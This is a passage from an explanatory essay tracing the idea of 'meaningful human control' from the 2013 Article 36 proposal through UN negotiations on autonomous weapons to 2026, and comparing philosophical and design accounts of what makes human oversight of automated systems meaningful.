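# Meaningful Human Control in Weapons, Medicine and AI Agents

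## Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough real influence over an automated system to direct it and to answer for what it does. A British disarmament group coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that can pick and attack targets on their own. Ethicists later applied it to clinical software, and by 2026 it had appeared in government guidance on AI agents. The phrase could spread beyond weapons because the same worry arises wherever software prepares or carries out a serious decision. An organisation can place a person somewhere in the process and call the result supervised, even if that person could change nothing in practice. In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote of automated decisions in general that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful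 involvement. The government scientific adviser Tom Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, added that the reviewer needs permission, and the practical power, to act on an independent judgement in the time available.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes one already in service, the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and needs no human approval of the particular target. Decision support is software that recommends a target, a diagnosis or a treatment and leaves the formal decision to a person. An AI agent turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out over many steps with software tools. A person is "in the loop" if the system needs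 their approval for each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. In either role, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, especially when the machine is usually right.

### From the Berlin Statement to Article 36

People had been talking about "human control" of weapons for some years before anyone used the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an early campaigning body, convened experts who issued the Berlin Statement. They warned of "the loss of human control over the maintenance of security", and over lethal force and the conduct of war.

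The US Department of Defense used the word "judgment" instead of "control". Its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify the level, and it applies to the use of force in general, so a commander need not judge each strike separately. UNIDIR grouped it with the view that a reliable, predictable, well-designed system can be under sufficient control without a person in the loop for each targeting decision. British policy at the time was that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control", which sounds stricter but did not define what would count as control.

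Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its 2013 commentary on the British Ministry of Defence's doctrine for unmanned systems used the full phrase, asking the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". Richard Moyes ran Article 36 and later collaborated with Heather Roff. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff recalls that he had three things in mind: adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack.

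The 2013 paper used the phrase in two ways, as the legal scholar Masoud Zamani points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Article 36 first describes control as something a government owes in every attack it makes. On the next page, it asks Britain not to develop systems that could attack without meaningful human control, which makes control the test of whether a weapon is permitted at all. Both uses have persisted. A state can accept the duty and still reject the ban, and several later did roughly that.

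Roff thinks most of the subsequent debate misread the idea, which she says never meant that a person must physically control the weapon. No one physically controls an arrow or a missile after release, but rules, procedures and chains of authority govern when people may release it. Requiring a human to push the button could even favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate weapon, merely because "there was a human somewhere". This is a fair objection to the crude reading, but it defines "control" very broadly. Almost any military has rules and procedures, and the word "meaningful" was meant to distinguish the adequate ones from the rest.

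### Why an undefined phrase suited diplomats

Roff reports that Moyes privately called "meaningful human control" a "political concept", a way to get states to a negotiating table. Nobody meant it as a finished standard. It suited that purpose partly because, as UNIDIR noted, governments and the public could use it whatever their technical knowledge. Delegates also didn't have to forecast what machines would be able to do in ten years, because the phrase named something to preserve rather than a technology to restrict. And it left room for ethics, which a purely legal or technical discussion tends to push aside.

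The phrase was useful mainly because states that disagreed could all endorse it. One delegate might take control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target, while another might take it to mean sound engineering. UNIDIR did not think the lack of a definition made the phrase unusable. The law of war already contains terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", that no treaty defines.

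A definition would also have been awkward, because any definition strict enough to exclude the weapons people feared risked excluding some that armies had owned for decades. At the first UN meeting on the subject, in May 2014, one participant proposed minimum standards for meaningful control, and the analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail them.

But the vagueness also caused confusion about what humans should control. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but by 2014, about a year after the phrase was coined and well before it spread beyond the military setting, people were repeating it without saying what the control was over. UNIDIR printed the heading "Meaningful Human Control over" followed by a blank, and asked whether speakers meant weapons, particular functions of weapons, or attacks. The United States objected to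 the word "control" itself, arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". In late 2016, Roff tried to persuade delegates that the American "judgment" and the campaigners' "control" amounted to the same thing, since both place legal duties on people and none on machines. Philosophers instead tried to specify what meaningful human control requires, using conditions they named tracking and tracing.

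### The wording in the UN talks

The diplomatic work took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a few states can delay agreement on wording for years. In 2016 the parties set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

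Governments that wanted a treaty had begun to define the phrase, and a July 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General collected their answers. They said humans should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and exercise whatever judgement the law of war requires. Humans should also be able to limit targets, duration, area and scale, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with engineering features and fits some weapons badly. For instance, nobody can call back a munition that selects its target after launch, yet it is fairly easy to establish who launched it.

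By the spring of 2025 the experts were working with a new expression, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It seems to combine the campaigners' word, "control", with the Pentagon's, "judgement", while "context-appropriate" suits the American position that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" fits every case. That May, Human Rights Watch's *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts online consultations* (2025) treated the expression as related to the meaningful human control the group had long campaigned for. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that it would accept either term. But it wanted an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, and the draft contained only duties to provide it. The drafters had kept the 2013 paper's use of the phrase as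 a duty and left out its use as a dividing line.

### What the experts' text requires

The fullest statement of that duty is the *Rolling text* (2025), a GGE on LAWS draft dated 18 December that served as the starting point for the 2026 sessions. It covers any working combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

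Context-appropriate human judgement and control, the experts wrote, "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. They had in mind chiefly the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take precautions in attack. States should ensure it by, among other measures:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
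- making sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- preventing the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation;
- providing for timely deactivation, "and/or" for mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
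- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Under the draft, states should also take steps against automation bias, train their personnel and give them interfaces they can understand. It prohibits the use of a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires.

None of these measures requires a person to approve a target, and most take effect before launch. The "and/or" in the fourth would allow a weapon that no one can recall, provided it disarms itself. UNIDIR pointed out that control of this kind has a long history, since the Hague Convention of 1907 already limited how long an unanchored sea mine could remain live. The experts applied this existing way of limiting weapons to autonomous ones, but it is much weaker than what most people would picture on hearing the words "human control".

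The text changed again in July 2026. Paragraph 36 kept the requirement of human judgement and control and the more specific measures beneath it, but dropped the restriction to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, urged states to keep this draft as a baseline. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made two main complaints. The first was that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, though the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. The second was that the draft did not confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change status; for example, a civilian bus may carry troops in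 the morning and schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it.

Both omissions bear directly on control. If no person will look at the target at the moment of the strike, the limits on permissible targets have to replace a person's judgement, so weakening those limits also weakens the control that remains.

Word order became a major issue in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modified both nouns. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the reasons states gave. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control over a running system. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may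 need, and that human judgement is the indispensable element. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, in Greece's case because the paragraph still made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked states to attach "human" to both words.

Delegations also disagreed about whether human control had to last throughout an operation. Some wanted the person to keep the capacity to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this came close to denying autonomy altogether, and that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a human could hardly intervene usefully. The ICRC, often the strictest participant in these talks, did not ask for continuous control either. In its view, the law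 does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but it does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Canada regarded the measures as dependent on context and not as cumulative obligations, whereas the ICRC called them a minimum that would become meaningless if states could treat them as optional.

On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In the December version, states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer such weapons. The chair explained, according to the United Nations transcript of that day, also titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Switzerland and Austria both described the remaining text as a minimum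 basis.

The group adopted its report the next day. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the European Journal of International Law's blog, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which fits the last hours of the session. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase. This is close to the ICRC's own view of control, but Türkiye concluded that the text should not lead to a binding treaty, while the ICRC wanted negotiations on one in 2027. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), still considered the report's affirmation of the need for human control and judgment a gain, and reported that 76 states now supported negotiations.

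The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft. The title of a side event during the September session included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). The phrase is still used outside the negotiating text. In early November, the German parliament's research service set out criteria for meaningful or effective control in the Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), including understanding of the system, predictability, a real possibility of intervention and the attribution of responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over use of force".

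That appeal came during the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November after a night of bargaining. The 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times's *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, led to a weaker deal that leaves open whether the rules will be binding, as CNA reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. Thirteen years after Article 36 published its paper, states have not settled how much control the instrument will require.

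### Three assumptions in the original wording

The phrase was based on a particular picture of an attack, which carried over to other fields less easily than the phrase itself. That picture is clearest in two texts: the 2013 paper and Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a briefing that Moyes presented to UN delegates in April 2016. Together they suggest three assumptions, though their wording supports some more strongly than others.

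The best supported of these is that there is a discrete decision to control. In 2013 Article 36 wrote of control over "individual attacks" and of "a positive action" by the operator, which most naturally means a single act at a particular moment. In 2016 it called the attack "a unit of legal management and tactical action". Lawyers need such a unit because they ask whether each attack was proportionate and whether it distinguished soldiers from civilians. Article 36 also warned that if states interpreted "an attack" more and more broadly, one human judgement might cover so much violence that it became meaningless. Still, an attack is not quite the same as a decision. UNIDIR observed in 2014 that control in the military sense includes intelligence collection, target identification, the weighing of civilian harm and the order to strike, and asked whether all of these needed it equally. The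 Article 36 texts clearly imply a bounded event, but they imply a single moment of choice less clearly, and mostly through the 2013 phrase "a positive action".

The phrase also implies an identifiable person who exercises the control. The 2013 proposal mentions a human "operator", and the 2016 elements include "accurate information for the user", which a particular person is supposed to receive and act on. Neither text implies that this person acts alone. As Roff describes the 2013 proposal, accountability extends to those who plan an attack as well as those who execute it, and the 2016 briefing calls for "accountability to a certain standard" without naming who is accountable. Both texts seem to presuppose a military organisation in which superiors and subordinates have known roles and an investigator can work out afterwards who authorised what.

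Time to deliberate has the weakest support. None of the three elements that Roff reports from 2013 mentions time, though information about the context is of little use to someone who has no time to take it in. The 2016 briefing is more explicit, referring to "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention". But "timely" can mean soon enough to make a difference, which allows a very hurried judgement, and a "potential" for intervention does not guarantee time to think. In 2014, UNIDIR offered sufficient time to intervene or exercise judgement as one possible meaning of "meaningful". It also asked what would happen to control once machines on both sides decided faster than people could follow, a question that reports of AI-assisted targeting have since made concrete. Article 36 plainly wanted a person to think before the attack, but it did not say how long that person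 would have.

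## What makes human control meaningful

Article 36 described what human control should involve but gave no test for telling adequate control from a sham. Lawyers, security analysts and philosophers have since proposed several tests. They agree that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough, but they disagree about whether anyone needs to be doing anything when the machine acts.

Three cases show the differences. In the first, a person sits in a room and presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about what the weapon will hit. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, took this case from the philosopher Peter Asaro to show what the word "meaningful" excludes. In the second, from Devitt's (2021) *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an archer shoots an arrow with stabilisers that steer it back onto the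 path the archer chose. Devitt judges that such an arrow is "not controlled by a human", although it follows human intent. In the third, a system that nobody watches reliably does what its makers would morally endorse.

### Definitions written for weapons

Article 36 listed four key elements of control in 2016. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned them into questions for the legal reviews that states conduct of new weapons. The elements are:

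- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting in which it will operate;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

All four come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A weapon recognises its targets by a "target profile", the sensor data it treats as the sign of a target. A weapon with a broad profile may need a smaller area and a shorter running time than one with a narrow profile. A reviewer would ask what else might match the profile, including people, and whether a commander can know enough about where and when the weapon will strike. Article 36 said that control carries human judgement into the working of a machine. It called "meaningful" a placeholder and did not say at what point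 control becomes insufficient. It did not ask for "absolute control", since people who use ordinary weapons are also unsure exactly what will happen.

Roff and Moyes explain the reasoning behind the elements in their 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that people broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control as unacceptable, and that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. They then locate control in three layers: design and training before a war, decisions about attacks during it, and accountability afterwards.

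Roff's later view grew out of these layers. She holds that control consists of processes and rules rather than a person physically operating the weapon. Her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law explains this through authorisation and delegation. A commander has the authority to use force and may delegate some of that authority. "Positive control" ensures that forces carry out authorised orders, and "negative control" prevents unauthorised use. In her view, an autonomous weapon that cannot operate within such rules is impermissible.

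The 2016 briefing narrows this apparently permissive standard by requiring control at the tactical level, so general orders from a senior commander are not enough. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and each attack needs its own legal judgement. Together, the two texts require much more than the existence of rules.

Horowitz and Scharre worked from existing practice. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and naval crews use weapons today and concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

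1. The operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre applied Scharre's objection, that strict standards would fail accepted weapons, to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and many accepted weapons, including thrown rocks, can't be recalled after release. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot has meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even with only seconds to decide and only sensor data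 to rely on, because the pilot uses that data and knowledge of the missile to judge whether the shot is lawful. Several people can also share the necessary knowledge. For example, one person may pick the target and another release the weapon, with each responsible for their own part. Because this method takes current practice as the baseline, it can't show that current practice is itself well enough controlled.

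Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for all weapons. They begin with three roles that a human must always fill. As a "fail-safe actor", the human stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the human preserves the legal conditions for criminal responsibility. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

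Humans can serve as a fail-safe because machines make errors that a person would easily avoid. In adversarial tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon that outperformed soldiers on average might therefore still need a person to catch its worst mistakes. The human role as a moral agent is more contested. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which disrespects no one when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the comparison reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the value of the life at stake.

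To decide how much control a given use requires, they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, running from most human control to least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
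5. A program selects and attacks in line with goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

"If-then" rules assign a level according to the mission, where it takes place and how the system works. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only defends against incoming shells and missiles, and level 3 for a strike that humans have already planned, where the operator merely confirms that nothing relevant has changed. Level 5 is ruled out unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that targeting decisions can still be reliably traced to a human.

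The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a "kill box" that the operator has drawn and chooses a target inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but see a human decision missing, since the missile makes the final choice. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified for Afghanistan to let a person pick the target with a laser, because a version with only the kill-box mode did not fit the rules of engagement there.

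### Tracking and tracing

The most general account comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that produced their decision respond to reasons and be their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help a person in need may fail the first requirement, because they see the reason to go out but can't act on it. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second.

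*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this theory to actions that people carry out through machines. It treats the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. The two requirements then become necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking is the condition that a system responds to the relevant human moral reasons. It must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", however many devices and layers of software stand between a person and the final effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the logical form of the condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the proposition that children are present at a target. A detection system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

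- if P were false, the system would not register P;
- if P were true, the system would register P.

The system must also track people's reasons. If a change in the morally relevant facts changed the reasons of the people responsible, the system's behaviour would have to change too. A good record is not enough to meet this condition. In one well-known example, an image classifier made no mistakes telling wolves from huskies in new pictures of the usual kind. But it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and each use needs its own threshold of reliability.

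Tracing requires that a system's actions can be traced to at least one person, such as a designer, programmer, commander or user, who has a proper moral understanding of them. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them, or judge them morally in other ways, for those effects.

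The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet no one satisfies the tracing condition. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for harm done through an automated system.

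Neither condition requires a person to be near the event in space or time, and neither guarantees good behaviour. A commander may carry out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the law of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this weapon as under meaningful human control, since it responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander knows what it will do. This is surely the right result, because the commander would have an excuse if the weapon were out of control. The definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, and that question is now disputed.

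Strictly speaking, two necessary conditions can only rule out that a system is under control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat them as jointly sufficient when they discuss the unlawful attack, and their account can confirm that a system is under control only if the conditions are read that way.

### Four properties for designers

Engineers have little to work with when told to make a system "responsive to moral reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four more practical properties that a team can design for. It illustrates them with a self-driving car whose driver must take over on request, and a hiring program that scores job applicants on video from their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice.

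- **A moral operational design domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated vehicle can function. The first property adds an explicit statement of the situations in which the system ought to operate, and requires it to stay within them. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought to be used on nails.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is driving.
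- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. In short, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. A manager who signs off on the hiring program's recommendations without examining the candidates has the authority to reject them but not, in practice, the ability to judge.
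- **Explicit links between the AI's actions and human decisions.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After the event, investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the human decisions behind it, so the organisation has to record them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property may require more than the original tracing condition did. The third also goes further than either original condition, because it requires that people be able to influence the system throughout its operation and return it to its moral domain if it leaves.

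### How the accounts judge the three cases

Several of these works discuss the button case directly. The other verdicts in the table follow from applying the definitions.

| Account | Button and light | Self-correcting arrow | Unwatched, reliable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not controlled | Controlled | Doubtful, and only within a single bounded attack |
| Roff | Not controlled | Controlled, if authorised | Controlled, if a human orders and legally judges each attack |
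| Horowitz and Scharre | Not controlled | Controlled, if the archer has the training | Left open |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not controlled | Controlled | Not controlled, except within very tight limits |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not controlled, unless control lies elsewhere | Controlled, if the flight is short | Controlled, if someone satisfies tracing |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Not controlled | Controlled within a suitable domain, if the flight is short | Not controlled, if nobody is able to step in |

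The button arrangement fails on all the accounts, though for different reasons. For Article 36 and for Horowitz and Scharre, it fails because the person lacks information. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, it formally reaches level 3 because nothing fires without a human action, but it still fails because someone who knows nothing about the target cannot act as a fail-safe. The levels alone therefore do not determine whether control is meaningful. On the tracking account, the arrangement fails because the person would press the button even if children were standing at the target.

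But the button-pressing case proves a lack of control only if nobody else made an informed decision about the attack. Suppose the light comes on only when an informed commander has chosen a lawful target. The attack could then be under human control, because Horowitz and Scharre allow an operator to rely on other people's decisions. The commander would be exercising that control, and the button-presser would contribute almost nothing.

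On the arrow, the other accounts differ more from Devitt's than from one another. Devitt's verdict uses "control" in the engineer's sense of steering. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking replaces this largely causal idea with the question of how far a system's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons. None of the other accounts requires steering either. Amoroso and Tamburrini put missiles that lock onto a target chosen by a human at level 1, the highest, and the arrow is the same kind of weapon. On Article 36's sliding scale, the arrow's short, predictable flight largely makes up for the fact that nobody can recall it. Training also matters. Devitt argues that a novice archer who shoots rashly and cannot judge the wind lacks meaningful control, and Horowitz and Scharre's third component leads to the same conclusion.

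The tracking account is harder to apply if a child steps in front of the target after the archer has let go, because for those few seconds the arrow does not respond to the reason that matters most. One can still say that archer and arrow together track well enough, since the archer would not have shot if the child had been there earlier, but that answer becomes weaker the longer the weapon is in the air. Devitt also imagines a projectile that aborts its own mission when a child walks into the targeted building, and asks whether it would still be under meaningful control. On the tracking account, it would be under more control than the plain arrow, even though only the machine does more. This is where tracking differs most clearly from the everyday meaning of "control".

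There is disagreement about whether the unwatched system is under human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, it can be fully under control if two conditions hold, neither of which is guaranteed by the description of the case. First, the system must be reliable in circumstances it has not yet encountered, unlike the husky classifier. Second, at least one person must understand the system and be in a position to recognise that they will be held responsible for it. Tracing may fail if the system's makers would approve of what it does but assume that the buyer is responsible.

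For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the same system is at level 5. They think such a weapon may fail in ways that its past performance does not reveal, and that no human decides whether its target should live. Roff imagines an autonomous combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats, chooses and fires a missile and returns home. She says it might well meet the standards of meaningful human control, or might not. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle whether the informed decision must concern the design, the rules of engagement or the particular attack. They note that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without approval for each shot, but that a human supervises those systems in real time.

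Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people be able to intervene, which puts them closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini than to the theory they started from. Their reason is practical, since moral disagreement will blur the limits of a system's proper domain and humans will have to decide when it should go beyond them. The hypothetical case removes this difficulty by stipulating that the system is reliable. If we accept that, a watcher adds little to safety, and only the objection about dignity remains. In practice nobody has that assurance about a weapon in a crowded setting, so the stricter accounts are the more sensible guide there.

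### Why responsibility is thought to require control

All of these accounts connect control with responsibility. The argument for the connection runs through Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and Amoroso and Tamburrini, and has four premises:

1. When an autonomous system does a grave wrong, some person ought to answer for it.
2. The system cannot answer for it.
3. A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had control over it.
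4. When a system selects its own actions, the people around it may lose that control.

Therefore, unless designers and institutions preserve human control, some grave wrongs will have nobody who can fairly answer for them.

One objection to the first premise is that victims need redress, and this does not require a guilty individual. The state that deployed the weapon could pay for all the damage to civilians, whether or not any commander was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that state responsibility mainly repairs harm, while a criminal conviction declares that an act was wrong. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's view that men, "not abstract entities", commit international crimes. This is a good reply for war crimes, but it is weaker for accidents that involve no crime, where compensation might be most of what justice requires.

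The second premise might not be true forever. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, says that responsibility needs a human "at least for now", which leaves room for machines that could one day bear it. The 2016 briefing by Roff and Moyes suggests a reply. It traces many of the puzzles about accountability to a slide from treating autonomous weapons as tools to treating them as moral or legal agents. If the weapons remain tools in law, existing rules on commanders' responsibility can apply. That is a reason to keep the premise as a matter of policy, but it does not rule out that a machine could one day be responsible.

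Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend the third premise against the case of a drunk driver, who lacks proper control at the moment of the crash but whom everyone still holds responsible. They trace the responsibility to the driver's earlier choice to drink knowing that they would drive. The premise therefore holds only if people can exercise the relevant control long before the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let the pilot do what they ought to do. If the pilot did so and the designers had failed in their own duties, responsibility moves to the designers.

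A more sweeping objection to the same premise is that nobody ever controls anything in the required sense, because every decision has prior causes. Rather than try to refute this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt the compatibilist view that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, provided they can respond to reasons. They also note that this view suits their subject because it does not imply that handing a decision to a machine automatically ends human responsibility.

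The fourth premise is the most disputed. Burri argues that a conscientious commander will deploy an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing morally permissible. He holds that a commander who deploys it elsewhere is responsible for the results, so there is no responsibility gap. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a related definition of control over uncertain outcomes, in which a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order.

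Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often can't know whether the situation is still similar in the relevant ways to the one they planned for. The Harpy loitering munition can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. If the weapon then strikes, the commander can say that the change was unforeseeable. The programmers, manufacturers and weapons reviewers can say that their roles were limited and that testing for every battlefield was impossible. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, and a court may find that no one had either. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real example of an accountability gap from early in the Iraq War in 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots.

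This reply establishes the premise that gaps can occur, but not that every autonomous weapon creates one. Burri's commander could know enough to answer for the result if the weapon operated in a small area, for a few minutes and against a distinctive target. So the argument supports limits that ensure someone understands well enough what the machine may do, but it does not by itself require a human to approve or watch each action.

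### Five purposes of control

Responsibility is only one reason people give for wanting human control. Davidovic thinks much of the debate has gone wrong by asking who should exercise control, and when, before asking what the control is for. She distinguishes five purposes.

Human control may improve safety and precision, because a human can catch errors or notice a change in context. If that is its purpose, the right place for the human is wherever works best, which is an empirical question.

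An institution may want to know who is responsible for a failure. Davidovic distinguishes this from accountability in a narrower sense, which can require only an explanation of why the system decided as it did. Software may sometimes supply that explanation, but it cannot take responsibility.

*Morality and dignity.* Some people think a machine should not make certain decisions about a person, even if it makes them accurately. Davidovic extends the concern beyond killing to end-of-life care and the allocation of medical resources.

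*Democratic engagement and consent.* The people subject to a decision may need to understand it well enough to accept or challenge it. In parole decisions, an accurate risk score with equal error rates across racial groups would not be enough if prisoners could not contest their own scores.

*Institutional stability.* The appearance of human control can help people trust an institution. A self-driving vehicle might have a human back-up because this reassures pedestrians, even if it makes no statistical difference to safety.

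Different purposes can require different kinds of control over the same weapon. If the aim is legal responsibility, a strict liability rule might be enough, because the law would treat the owner as in control and hold them liable for any malfunction, even if they hadn't touched the weapon that day. That rule would do nothing for the target's dignity, which on most accounts requires a human to be the last link in the chain and, in a meaningful sense, the immediate cause of the death. A state could therefore fully satisfy one demand for "meaningful human control" while ignoring another.

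The five purposes also help explain why the accounts disagree. Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles correspond closely to safety, responsibility and dignity, and their model is strict largely because they require all three at once. Tracing serves responsibility, but neither tracing nor tracking ensures that a human makes the decision about a target at the moment of the strike. None of the weapons accounts deals much with consent, since attackers don't seek the consent of enemy soldiers. Stability fits least well, because the campaigners added "meaningful" to rule out control that exists only for show, and Davidovic herself leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason for keeping a human involved.

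### Which accounts apply beyond weapons

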